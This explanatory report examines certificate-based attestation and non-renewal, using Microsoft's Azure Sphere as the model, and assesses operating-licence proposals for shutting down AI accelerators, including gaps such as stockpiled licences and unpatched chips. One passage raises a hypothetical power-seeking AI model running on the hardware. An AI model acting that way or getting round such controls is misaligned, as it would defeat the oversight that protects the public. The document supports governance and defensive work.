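# Cloud-mediated certificate revocation as a shutdown mechanism for AI hardware: the Azure Sphere model and its limits in data centres

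## Certificates, attestation and what it takes to stop a chip

Many internet-connected devices carry a digital certificate, a signed, time-limited statement that a public key belongs to a named device or service. Other computers check the certificate before they deal with the device. The issuer can cut the device off remotely by cancelling the certificate or declining to issue the next one. Azure Sphere, a Microsoft service for the small processors inside appliances and industrial equipment, checks each device about once a day and withholds a new certificate from any device that fails.

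Researchers in AI governance have proposed a similar-sounding mechanism for accelerators, the specialised AI chips that fill data centres. It would let a government, a manufacturer or an international body stop a chip after it has been sold and installed. Azure Sphere is only a working comparison for these proposals, because Microsoft designed it for microcontrollers, which are far smaller and cheaper. How far the comparison holds depends mostly on what "stop" means.

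### Why stop a chip that is already in use

The most immediate reason is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company who allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send China servers full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, observes that export controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale and can detect diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

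Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argues that stolen or smuggled chips would lose their value if they needed up-to-date digital permission to run. Among proposals for international agreements, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large-scale AI development on existing hardware.

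The danger may also come from the AI system itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for focusing on people who should not have the chip, when the threat might be an AI model already running on it.

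Whether the chip's holder resists a shutdown depends on which of these reasons is behind it. A smuggler or a state breaking a treaty has the chip in hand and will resist. A laboratory alarmed by its own model may welcome help, and the remedy there is simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists disconnecting the data centre from its main and backup power as an emergency measure, though this would disrupt any important non-AI work in the same building. A remote mechanism is therefore useful mainly where nobody with authority can physically cut the power.

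### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who needs it. The owner can use the private key to sign a message by computing a signature, a short string that depends on both the key and the exact text of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible in practice.

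A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. Certificates identify the holder. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet's standard for certificates, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject. A trusted organisation, the certification authority, signs this binding along with the certificate's start and end dates.

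The relying party is the person or computer that checks a certificate and decides whether to deal with the device that presents it. Microsoft's technical glossary describes it as the entity that uses information from a certificate to make a security decision. A relying party normally starts with the public keys of only a few authorities. If an unfamiliar authority signed the certificate, the relying party needs a second certificate that certifies that authority, and possibly a third, until it reaches a key it already holds. This series of certificates is called a certificate chain.

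A certificate can travel over untrusted networks and sit in unsecured storage because anyone can check its signature and dates. But the issuer cannot take a certificate back, since every copy still passes these checks until its end date.

### How a device proves itself

A water company might use a small controller to run a pump and send readings to its server. At the factory, the controller's chip generates a key pair and stores the private key where software cannot read it, and the manufacturer records the public key. The protected hardware that holds the device's secret keys is its root of trust, and all the other security checks depend on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, applies the term to components that produce no evidence about themselves, so the checking party has to rely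 on a manufacturer to vouch for them.

When the controller powers up, a small program fixed in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before letting it run. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. This process, called secure boot, takes place entirely inside the device, needs no network, and prevents software without a valid signature from starting. During this process, the chip can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of each program, a short value that changes if the program changes, and keep it where later software cannot alter it.

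Secure boot gives a distant server no evidence that any of this happened. In remote attestation, the device sends the server a signed report proving which chip it is and what software it started. For the pump, the exchange works as follows.

1. The manufacturer's server sends the controller a nonce, a number used once.
2. The chip combines the nonce with its recorded fingerprints, signs the combination with its private key and returns it.
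3. The server checks the signature against the public key from the factory, which establishes which chip answered. It checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent, since otherwise an intruder could record a healthy answer on Monday and replay it on Friday. It also compares the fingerprints with those of software the manufacturer currently accepts.
4. If everything matches, the server issues a certificate valid for, say, one day. The controller presents it to the water company's server, which then accepts the pump's readings.

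Microsoft describes the same general pattern for Azure Sphere, with certificates that last roughly a day. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model. The manufacturer's server issues the certificate, as a passport office issues a passport, and the pump controller presents it to the water company's server, as a citizen presents a passport at an immigration desk. The water company's server then decides how to respond.

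The attestation exchange establishes only that a chip is genuine and its software is current. It doesn't check who owns the chip or what it is computing, so a smuggled accelerator could pass. To withhold a certificate from that accelerator, the issuer would have to learn about the smuggling some other way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location as a separate problem, which a regulator might approach by timing a chip's replies to servers at known positions.

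### Withdrawing trust

Revocation means declaring a certificate untrustworthy before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the private key. Adams's encyclopedia entry *Certificate Revocation* (2011) defines it cautiously, as the process of "attempting to ensure" that relying parties do not use the certificate. The simplest technique Adams describes is to publish the information and hope that relying parties check it. In the version that Cooper and colleagues standardised, the authority regularly signs and publishes a list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and each relying party has to fetch a recent copy. If the authority updates the list weekly, a relying party may not learn of a revocation for up to a week. Online lookups shorten the delay, but the relying party must then trust the lookup service as well. Neither method requires anyone to send anything to the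 pump controller.

The alternative is non-renewal, in which the issuer lets a certificate or licence expire and refuses to issue the next one. If the pump's certificate lasts a day, the issuer can cut the pump off by declining the next day's request. Housley (2024) explains in *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* that authorities issuing short-lived certificates do not publish revocation information, because such a certificate expires before anyone could detect a problem, report it and tell others. The relying party needs a reasonably accurate clock but no revocation list. One drawback is that a breakdown has the same effect as a refusal. Birkholz and colleagues count an unreachable verifier (the server that judges the device's evidence) among the ways the passport model can fail, and a device that cannot reach its verifier ends up without a current certificate even if nobody meant to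 cut it off.

A manufacturer can also send a software update. Unlike revocation and non-renewal, an update changes the device itself, but it works only if it reaches the device, the device installs it, and the operator (whoever physically controls the hardware and its network connection) cannot restore the old version afterwards. Rollback protection prevents this restoration by using a hardware record to stop the device from running older, withdrawn software. In Petrie's account, the record is a counter that can only go up and holds the lowest version number the chip will accept. *IoT Security in Best Practice*, a presentation by Hunt, a senior Azure Sphere engineer, lists the ability to block all earlier versions of the operating system among that product's features.

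### Three meanings of "shutdown"

People use "shutdown" and "kill switch" for outcomes that have little in common for the operator, so it helps to name each outcome separately.

1. *Shutdown by isolation*: other services refuse to deal with the device. The pump's certificate lapses, the water company's server rejects its readings, and the pump goes on pumping.
2. *Shutdown by update*: the device installs an update that disables it. The pump stops, provided that the update gets through.
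3. *Shutdown by licence*: the device itself refuses to compute without a current operating licence. The pump stops when its permission runs out, even if no message reaches it.

An operating licence is a signed permission, limited by time or use, that a chip needs in order to run at full speed or at all. In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence is a small signed file that names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. It also carries a serial number so that the chip can reject a licence it has already used. His sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a little under six days on a chip that ticks two billion times a second. The chip checks the regulator's signature, counts down as it works, and at zero halts and checks for another licence. The regulator can withdraw permission by no longer issuing licences, so the licence acts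 as a dead man's switch, a control that stops a machine unless permission keeps arriving.

O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that limits the chip when no valid licence is present. Each part has some precedent. Modern GPUs already track many of the quantities a meter might count, and Intel sells licences that unlock certain functions on its chips under the name Intel On Demand. O'Gara and colleagues note that secure boot already includes an extreme throttling action, since a chip with inauthentic firmware (its built-in low-level software) does not start. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* favours adjustable slowing instead, because many threats do not call for a complete stop, which would also disrupt other work on the same system.

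A certificate alone can shut a device down only by isolating it, because a certificate cannot throttle the device. The water company's server checks the pump's certificate before accepting a reading, so if the certificate is revoked or not renewed, the server stops accepting the pump's readings. The pump's processor can still execute instructions, because it does not check the certificate first. Azure Sphere works the same way. Hunt states that its secure boot uses no certificates and that devices continue to operate while disconnected.

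The effect of isolating a device depends on how much it needs other machines. A payment terminal is close to useless if no bank will accept connections from it. Accelerators training an AI model, however, mostly exchange data with one another, often inside a single building. O'Gara and colleagues report that many leading AI developers are seeking better security through measures such as air-gapping (keeping machines off outside networks). An operator who works that way would lose little if an outside service stopped recognising the chips.

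The relying party can also be inside the device, where it can control whether the device keeps running. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer in a protected part of a device that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh confirmation of the device's health. It is designed to defeat malware that blocks updates, and it returns the device to a good state instead of permanently disabling it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketches a stronger version for AI chips. A co-processor on the chip would hold a signed "certificate", which a regulator would periodically renew, and the chip would slow down or stop if it lapsed. This certificate is really an operating licence, because the chip's own circuitry acts on it. Ansari, who rates his 20 mechanisms from deployable now to speculative, places enforcement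 embedded in hardware among the least mature.

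## How Azure Sphere checks its devices and withdraws their trust

Azure Sphere is mature by comparison. Microsoft launched it commercially in 2020 and was still issuing updates in autumn 2026. Manufacturers buy a microcontroller, a low-cost computer on a single chip, and build it into their own products. Microsoft supplies a Linux-based operating system for the chip and runs a cloud service, the Azure Sphere Security Service, which authenticates the devices, delivers their updates and collects their error reports. Microsoft's *What is Azure Sphere?* gives the example of a dishwasher maker whose machines report water and drying temperatures to the company's servers, so that it can spot a failing part and notify the customer.

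### The attack behind the design

Microsoft's standard example of the danger is the Mirai botnet of 2016. Attackers took over internet-connected security cameras by trying default passwords, then ordered them to flood targets with traffic, which cut off internet access in a large part of the eastern United States. The attack used about 150,000 cameras, according to Nightingale and Orwick (2020) in *Nineteen cybersecurity best practices used to implement the seven properties*, a Microsoft white paper on how the system works. They argue that a device's danger depends on how many copies exist as well as on what it does. Even a sensor that reports when a cactus needs water could become a weapon if its maker sold enough of them with the same flaw. A maker that cannot update such devices remotely has to recall them or send people to repair them.

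Azure Sphere's checks are designed to protect against a stranger on the internet who wants the device to run unauthorised software. The design relies on Microsoft, the manufacturer and the device's owner all wanting to prevent this.

### Identity from the factory

Each Azure Sphere chip has a root of trust called the Pluton security subsystem, which is a separate block of circuitry. Stiles's *The Hardware Security Platform Behind Azure Sphere* describes the first of these chips, the MT3620 from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Its main processor runs at 500 MHz and has 4 MB of memory. Pluton has its own processor core and a small bank of fuses, which hold cryptographic keys, the chip's security state and a record of withdrawn software. Each fuse stores one bit, which the hardware can write once and never restore.

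During manufacturing, Pluton generates two key pairs and burns them into the chip's fuses. It uses one pair only for attestation and the other for general cryptography. The random numbers behind the keys come from a hardware generator that shuts itself down if its output stops looking random. No software can read the private keys, not even Microsoft's most trusted code on the chip. Software can only request that Pluton carry out operations with them.

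Many manufacturers generate keys in a dedicated secure machine and then transfer them to the chip. Nightingale and Orwick prefer to generate them inside the chip, because someone could intercept or copy a key during the transfer. The chip maker then sends the public keys to Microsoft, so Microsoft knows about every genuine chip before anyone builds it into a product. Microsoft doesn't need a certificate to authenticate these keys, since it collected them at the source. But it must protect the collection process, because anyone who slipped extra public keys into it could pass off counterfeit chips as real ones. The scheme also has no obvious way to enrol a chip that left the factory without having its public keys collected, which matters when comparing it with accelerators already in use.

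### Signed software

At the same stage of manufacture, Microsoft burns one of its public keys into the fuses. Secure boot starts by using this key to verify the bootloader (the first replaceable program to run) and a bundle of more public keys and certificates. Pluton uses the keys in that bundle to check everything else, including the operating system and the manufacturer's applications. Microsoft can replace the bundle, but it can never revoke the key in the fuses, so it gives very few employees access to the matching private key.

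An Azure Sphere device checks a signature every time it loads software, according to Microsoft's *Azure Sphere is updating its Certificate and Trusted Key Stores* (2026). Microsoft changes its signing keys every few years, and it scheduled the latest change for 30 March 2026. It planned to send devices an enlarged key bundle a week earlier, so that they would accept software signed with either the old keys or the new one. An image that Microsoft has signed generally stays trusted after such a change, so Microsoft needs other tools to retire old software.

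An Azure Sphere device does not use certificates when it boots, so an expired or missing one cannot stop it from starting. Nightingale and Orwick explain that the standard certificate format is complicated, and that errors in the code that reads it have let attackers bypass secure boot on other platforms. Azure Sphere's designers kept certificate handling out of the most trusted code for that reason.

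### The daily check

During secure boot, Pluton merges the fingerprint of each program into a register with a one-way hash function H. If the register holds *r*<sub>i−1</sub> and the next program has fingerprint *h*<sub>i</sub>, the new value is

*r*<sub>i</sub> = H(*r*<sub>i−1</sub>, *h*<sub>i</sub>).

The final number, the measured-boot value, depends on every program loaded and the order in which they were loaded. Software cannot run the function backwards or set the register to a chosen value, and only a reset of the whole chip clears the register. An attacker who takes over the device's software after startup therefore cannot make the register show a clean start.

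The device connects to the security service and proves its state as follows.

1. It checks for a newer bundle of keys and certificates over an unprotected connection. An impostor could intercept this connection, but the device accepts only a bundle signed with the key that matches the one in its fuses, so the impostor could at worst supply an old genuine bundle. This step lets a device that has spent months in a warehouse reconnect even if its stored certificates have expired.
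2. The device opens an encrypted connection to the security service and uses a stored certificate to confirm that it has reached Microsoft.
3. The nonce exchange follows. Pluton signs the service's nonce and the measured-boot value with the private attestation key, and the device also sends the individual measurements. The service uses them to recalculate the expected value and decides whether Microsoft still trusts the software in question.

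Nightingale and Orwick describe three possible results.

| What the service finds | Update certificate | Customer certificate | What the device can do online |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip with trusted software | Issued | Issued | Get updates and connect to other services |
| A genuine chip with signed software that Microsoft no longer trusts | Issued | Withheld | Get updates only |
| An invalid measurement or signature | Withheld | Withheld | Neither |

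The device uses the update certificate to connect to Microsoft's update service, where it also uploads error reports. It uses the customer certificate to identify itself to all other services, such as the manufacturer's server or Azure IoT Hub, Microsoft's service for exchanging data with large numbers of devices. As in the passport model, these services rely on Microsoft's judgement of the device.

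Microsoft can use the middle result when it discovers a serious flaw in software it has already signed. The signature still shows that the software is authentic, but Microsoft can mark the software as untrusted on the server. An affected device then has to update and attest again before it can reach its usual services. According to Nightingale and Orwick, an older release passes until Microsoft decides that it is too dangerous to trust. Microsoft's overview is less exact, saying that the certificate verifies that a device's software is up to date.

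Microsoft's *Certificate use with Azure Sphere* gives the customer certificate's lifetime as 24 hours, although a Microsoft blog version of the same text gives about 25. The certificate contains the chip's identity and the public key from a new pair that the chip creates during attestation. The chip keeps the private key only in protected working memory and loses it on restarting. A device therefore has to attest again after a day or after any reboot, whichever comes first.

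Microsoft chose the short lifetime to avoid managing revocation for billions of devices. Nightingale and Orwick point out that if certificates were long-lived, the list of revoked ones might not fit in a small device's memory after a large attack.

Long-lived certificates still cause trouble elsewhere in the system. In October 2026 Microsoft announced that someone had compromised six private keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues certificates for websites. Anyone with those keys could impersonate a site to any software that still trusted them. A component of the Azure Sphere developer software trusted the affected authorities, so Microsoft released a new version, announced it in its *azure sphere* blog feed, and asked customers to install it as a priority. The incident did not involve Microsoft's own keys.

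### Updates and one-time fuses

Microsoft can remotely replace every program on the chip except the code in read-only memory, and manufacturers update their applications through the same service. Before updating the operating system, the device stores a compressed copy of the working version. If the new version fails to start or keeps crashing, the device restores the old one, reports the failure and tries the update again later.

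An application can ask to delay an update that would interrupt something important, such as a kitchen appliance in the middle of a job. Microsoft's *Defer device updates* gives the limit as 24 hours for operating-system updates and 167 hours, almost a week, for application updates. The application gets ten seconds' warning before it can request a delay, and the update goes ahead once the limit has passed. According to a Microsoft support answer, the limit runs from when the device is notified of the update. A device that reconnects after a month offline can still put off an operating-system update for another day. The manufacturer, which writes the application, decides whether to use this option.

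Azure Sphere uses one-time fuses for rollback protection. PennyO (2020) explains in *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* that the device blows a fuse when it updates to certain releases. During any later installation, the bootloader compares the number of blown fuses with the number expected by the software being installed. If the device has three blown fuses and the software expects two, the software is too old, so the installation fails and the device goes back to the last version that worked.

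Microsoft used this mechanism in September 2022. Devices that installed release 22.09 could no longer run operating system versions earlier than 22.07, according to Microsoft's *General Availability* (2022). In March 2026 Microsoft said this was its most recent use of the fuses. It uses them sparingly because each chip has a limited number.

Attestation is more precise than the fuses because Microsoft can stop trusting a single program, one release or a range of releases by changing what its server accepts, whereas a blown fuse rules out everything before a given version. But attestation affects only what the device can reach online. A connected device with distrusted software will normally update and stop running it, while an offline device will keep running it. The fuses control what the device will run, but the device blows them only during an update. A device that never received release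 22.09 did not blow its fuses and could still run the older versions.

### What "revocation" has meant in practice

In December 2020 a customer asked how to revoke a device, and Microsoft replied on its support forum that there was no way to do it. The device belonged permanently to the customer's account. An earlier version of the answer had seemed to suggest moving the device into a group with updates turned off. Microsoft corrected this on 3 December, explaining that the move would only stop the device from receiving updates and that the device would "continue to authenticate and send data". The employee who replied filed a feature request on the customer's behalf.

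Azure Sphere decided every day whether to issue each device a certificate, and it based each decision on the chip's authenticity and its software. A stolen pump controller with healthy software would pass both tests. Withdrawing trust from that software would have cut off every other device running the same release. Microsoft held a separate public key for each chip, so it could presumably have refused a single one, but it offered customers no way to request this.

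On 28 May 2025, Microsoft's *Azure Sphere May 2025 Services release is now available* (2025) announced that customers could now have a device blocked from receiving certificates by contacting support. The post suggests this for lost or stolen devices and for those that an organisation wants to retire. Services that accept Azure Sphere certificates, such as Azure IoT Hub, no longer trust a blocked device. The block works by non-renewal, meaning that Microsoft refuses the next certificate. The announcement doesn't mention any way to cancel the one that the device already holds.

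The block does not directly affect credentials from other issuers. According to Microsoft's certificate documentation, an application may identify itself with a certificate from an outside authority. Some company Wi-Fi networks also require their own certificates, which the customer's network administrator has to arrange. A blocked device could presumably stay on such a network until the administrator removed it.

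The announcement also does not specify whether the block covers the update certificate. If it does, a blocked device can no longer reach the update service, the only remote channel through which Microsoft or the manufacturer could change its software. A manufacturer wanting to disable a stolen device with an update would then have to send the update before requesting the block.

### A blocked pump

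Suppose the water company's pump controller uses Azure Sphere. It passes attestation at 09:00 on Monday and receives a certificate that expires at 09:00 on Tuesday. The company then discovers a problem and contacts support, and the block takes effect at 10:00 on Monday. The controller still holds a valid certificate, so the company's server can go on accepting its readings for up to 23 more hours.

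In general, a blocked device's certificate remains valid for 24 hours minus the time since its last renewal. If devices renew only when their certificates expire, a block at a random moment leaves 12 hours of validity on average and almost 24 at worst. The total delay also includes the time needed to notice the problem and get an answer from support.

The wait can be shorter. If the controller restarts at 14:00 on Monday, it loses the private key for its certificate and has to attest again, and the service refuses. A thief who has to unplug the controller to carry it away would therefore end its trusted status at once, if the block was already in place. The water company can also reject the device at its own server without waiting for Microsoft.

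Strictly speaking, the 23-hour limit applies to new connections. Microsoft says that IoT Hub authenticates a device's certificate when a connection opens, at least for the two messaging protocols that devices commonly use. If the certificate expires while a connection is open, the outcome depends on whether the receiving service checks it again.

By 09:00 on Tuesday the controller can no longer open an authenticated connection to the company's server, but it can still run the pump. Nightingale and Orwick state that a disconnected device "boots and runs its applications whether or not it has attestation-derived certificates". They are describing devices that have lost their internet connection, and Microsoft's announcement of the block doesn't discuss local operation. The same should be true of a blocked device, though, because secure boot doesn't check for a certificate. A manufacturer could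 choose to write an application that stops working when it loses contact with its server, but Azure Sphere would not enforce this.

Azure Sphere thus fails closed for connections but fails open for the device's own work. Nightingale and Orwick defend this design, arguing that battery-powered and mobile devices cannot count on a continuous connection and that people would be unhappy if a home appliance stopped working because their Wi-Fi router had failed. They advise manufacturers to require a connection only for functions that cannot work without one.

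Some customers depend on this. In *Offline SW update*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Boross (2024) describes a company with a significant number of Azure Sphere devices at sites without internet access, generally underground. Staff updated them by running commands on the devices, sometimes 100 or so at a time, or by stretching very long network cables to them. Without those cables, such devices cannot complete the daily check or hold a current certificate. They also don't use any online service they could be shut out of, so nobody at the site would notice if Microsoft blocked one.

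The same arrangement limits the damage when Microsoft's service fails. *Resolved* (skothari, 2021) reports that a database failure disrupted the security service for about 90 minutes on 11 February 2021. If certificates expire evenly through the day and devices renew them at the last moment, about one device in sixteen would need a new certificate during an outage of that length. Those devices could temporarily lose their online connections, but their local applications would keep running.

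### The end of the service in 2031

On 20 March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would retire Azure Sphere. It will stop issuing certificates and providing software updates on 31 July 2031 (Microsoft, 2026). From then on, every device will be in much the same position as a blocked one. The last 24-hour certificates should expire on about 1 August 2031, after which even a healthy device will be unable to use one to prove itself to Azure IoT Hub or a manufacturer's server.

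Microsoft says that devices will operate as they do today until the retirement date, but warns that authentication and connectivity will suffer afterwards. Its retirement notice doesn't describe any command to stop the devices. Since they can start and run without certificates, their local functions should continue, but Microsoft will no longer fix newly discovered flaws. Manufacturers whose products must work after that date will need to redesign them around a different chip. Microsoft suggests combining other secure microcontrollers with its remaining services for managing device identities and updates.

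The hardware has a shorter timetable. The MT3620 reached the end of its product life on 31 July 2026, which was also the last day customers could renew licence agreements for further production. Release 26.09 of the operating system included the last major update to its Linux kernel before retirement. In 2018 Stiles presented an operating system that Microsoft would secure for a device's ten-year lifetime, but a product built in late 2026 will be secured for less than five years.

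The retirement also shows how much the effects of non-renewal depend on what the device does without a certificate. If Microsoft had made the processor check for a current certificate before running, the retirement would stop every Azure Sphere device in the first days of August 2031, including those that had never failed a check.

### Permission to connect and permission to compute

Much of this would be useful to anyone trying to keep track of AI chips. The factory record gives each chip an identity that software cannot copy. Because certificates are short-lived, each device must prove its health about once a day to stay connected. Microsoft can deliver a repair to connected devices within days. If Microsoft stops trusting a software release, it can have services reject devices still running that release without contacting each service separately.

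Microsoft built this system to keep outsiders from taking over devices. Nightingale and Orwick expect attackers to compromise applications eventually, so each application declares in advance which internet addresses it may contact, and the device blocks all others. An attacker who takes over an application cannot add addresses to its list. The list limits where the device can send data, but neither it nor the daily check measures how much computing the device has done.

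Azure Sphere does include one kind of permission that the device itself enforces. A developer who needs to debug a finished device or run test software on it must obtain a signed file, called a device capability, from the security service. Each capability works on only one chip. Petrie's proposed operating licence for AI chips is also a signed file tied to one chip, but an AI chip without a valid licence would stop computing, whereas an Azure Sphere device without a capability runs its normal applications and keeps its debugging functions locked.

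## The case for operating licences on chips that already exist

Supporters of operating licences for AI chips argue that a first version needs no new hardware, because recent data-centre chips already verify signed firmware, track their own use and keep records that their owners cannot easily reset.

Licences also let a regulator shut down a chip without sending it an "off" command. In his 2025 work on off-switches, Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send a command to a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and kept it off the internet. A regulator who can refuse to renew a licence doesn't have to find the chip, because the operator has to come back for the next one.

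### The CNAS proposal

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the policy case for operating licences. They consider export controls a blunt tool. Controls broad enough to work cost American firms sales and may push buyers towards other suppliers, and smugglers still evade them. With licences, the United States could sell chips more widely and act only against buyers who break the terms.

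The proposal centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require a licence, that the licence is current. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence periodically. CNAS says a licence would be useful if, for example, the owner obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or the user refuses to take part in a legally required check on what the chip is doing.

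Separately, the firmware condition would require owners to install fixes for newly found security flaws to keep their chips running. Azure Sphere puts similar pressure on its customers, but the penalty is a lost connection.

Aarne, Fist and Withers say that none of this requires secret monitoring or back doors, and they would apply it mainly to data-centre chips, leaving most consumer hardware alone. They acknowledge that the module would also need someone to track who owns each chip and, in some settings, inspect the hardware for tampering.

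Current AI chips have only some parts of this architecture, so CNAS proposes introducing it in stages. Firmware updates would come first, and they are the only stage that clearly applies to chips that already exist. They would give exported chips an early form of operating licence linked to the terms of their export licence, as an extra precaution for sales already planned to places where diversion is likely. Devices would then be made tamper-evident, so that an inspector could see whether someone had interfered with them. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimates that leading firms could close the gaps in as little as 18 months of concentrated work, or up to four years, with hardware security as the main difficulty.

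Chipmakers would need a reason to do this work. The report suggests "advance export market commitments", in which the US Department of Commerce would promise firms continued or wider access to foreign markets if they added specified security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would instead keep today's controls and extend them only for less secure chips. It lists offline licensing among the features that could help a chip qualify as secure.

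### Petrie's firmware design

In 2024, Petrie outlined what the smallest useful version of the firmware stage might look like. He wanted a design that a manufacturer could deliver within a year, ideally to chips it had already sold. In his design, the chip checks its memory for an unused licence after secure boot and again whenever its allowance of clock cycles runs out. If it finds none, it reports the problem and will not run computations until someone supplies a licence.

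Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to regulate. Chips probably also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. The regulator would need a finer measure only to allow some kinds of work and forbid others. Petrie expects the change to be simpler than the limits NVIDIA put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because those had to recognise what the chip was doing.

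The design depends on three hardware features:

- *Firmware verification* prevents the owner from loading altered firmware that skips the licence check.
- *Rollback protection* prevents the owner from returning to the manufacturer's own older firmware, which carries a valid signature but has no licence check.
- *Secure non-volatile memory* keeps its contents when the power is off and resists rewriting by the owner. It holds the chip's identity and the record of used licences. Without it, an owner might use one licence repeatedly or share it among thousands of chips.

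Petrie's evidence that current chips have these features is a product brief for the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. According to the brief, a security device authenticates the GPU's firmware before allowing it to boot, and supports rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers that the chip also has the third feature, secure memory, because rollback protection has to store the minimum firmware version somewhere secure. He adds that the brief doesn't state how much of that memory is free. His claim therefore rests on a short public document and a reasonable inference, not on a test of the hardware.

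The regulator's public key would be part of the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. The scheme therefore depends on both the regulator and the manufacturer keeping their private keys secret. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences, and anyone who stole the manufacturer's could sign firmware that ignored them. To limit the damage from a stolen regulator's key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction, such as two-thirds, of an approved group.

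He estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. New chips with stronger hardware protection could follow in two to four years. They would accept the same licence files, so the regulator could keep the same approval process.

### Getting the firmware onto chips already sold

Manufacturers could install the licensing firmware on new chips at the factory and set the rollback counter before shipping them. On chips already in use, the owner has to install the firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to do so. Failing that, governments could make the update a condition of favourable treatment in future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

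These incentives should work on a company that expects to keep buying chips openly. They would do little to persuade a smuggler who already has an H100 with the old firmware. Until somebody installs the update, that chip has no licence check and no record that forbids the older version. Azure Sphere's fuses likewise don't forbid older software until the device installs an update.

Firmware licensing could therefore cover chips whose owners cooperate when the firmware is installed. If a thief later stole one of those chips, or the owner resold it illegally, the chip would run out of licences. Licensing would mostly not cover chips that smugglers already hold.

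Some advocates of licensing do not expect it to reach existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a version that depends on manufacturers including the feature in future generations, which would probably require a law or a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists firmware-based licences for current chips as something that "may be possible". O'Gara and colleagues argue that the attempt is worthwhile because manufacturers are producing chips without these controls in growing numbers. Every year spent redesigning hardware therefore adds to the stock that is harder to govern.

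### How soon a refusal takes effect

A licensed chip keeps running until it has used up the licences it holds. Petrie would like chips to store several licences, so that work doesn't stop whenever one runs out. If each lasted almost six days, like his sample licence, a chip with one fresh licence in use and three in storage could run for about 23 days after the regulator stopped issuing more.

Owners might also save up licences in case of a future shutdown. The sample licence has no expiry date, so a chip left switched off with an unused licence could presumably run on it years later. Petrie suggests that regulators grant a chip new licences only after receiving signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a licence with an expiry date, which would close this loophole if the chip also had a clock that its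 owner could not set back.

Shorter licences would make a shutdown faster, but they could exhaust the chip's secure memory. Petrie proposes recording used licences in spare one-time fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence takes one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years can accept a new licence only every 18 days on average. Daily renewal, as on Azure Sphere, would take about 1,800 fuses.

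Restarts would use up the fuses even faster, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence and has to begin another. A chip with 100 spare fuses could therefore start at most 100 times.

Petrie also describes an alternative that needs no record of used licences. At startup the chip generates a request containing fresh random data, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it. This is close to the nonce exchange on Azure Sphere. Petrie considers the alternative more complex, and the owner would need a new signature from the regulator every time the chip started.

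None of these arrangements requires the chip itself to be online. For air-gapped machines, Petrie imagines owners collecting the chips' identity numbers and applying by email or through a web portal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the regulator could return the licences on a physical drive. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from manufacturers, because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity, but would let them distribute approved licences from their existing servers.

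### RAND's version: one per cent of full speed

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published their own proposal, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, in January 2024, the same month as the CNAS report. It aims to find technical solutions that would exempt some chips from export classifications. Petrie's firmware design builds on both reports.

In RAND's Offline Licensing scheme, as Ansari recounts it, a GPU whose licence expires keeps running at 1% of its computational performance. A training run that normally takes three months would take about 25 years, which is close to a shutdown for anyone training a large model. But the chip would still respond and could do small jobs, so a missed renewal might be easier to diagnose and repair than on a chip that had stopped.

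*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another way to soften the effect of an expired licence. A licence could cover only particular actions, such as a very large training run. If general use also required a licence, the chip could still permit a basic set of safe actions after the licence expired.

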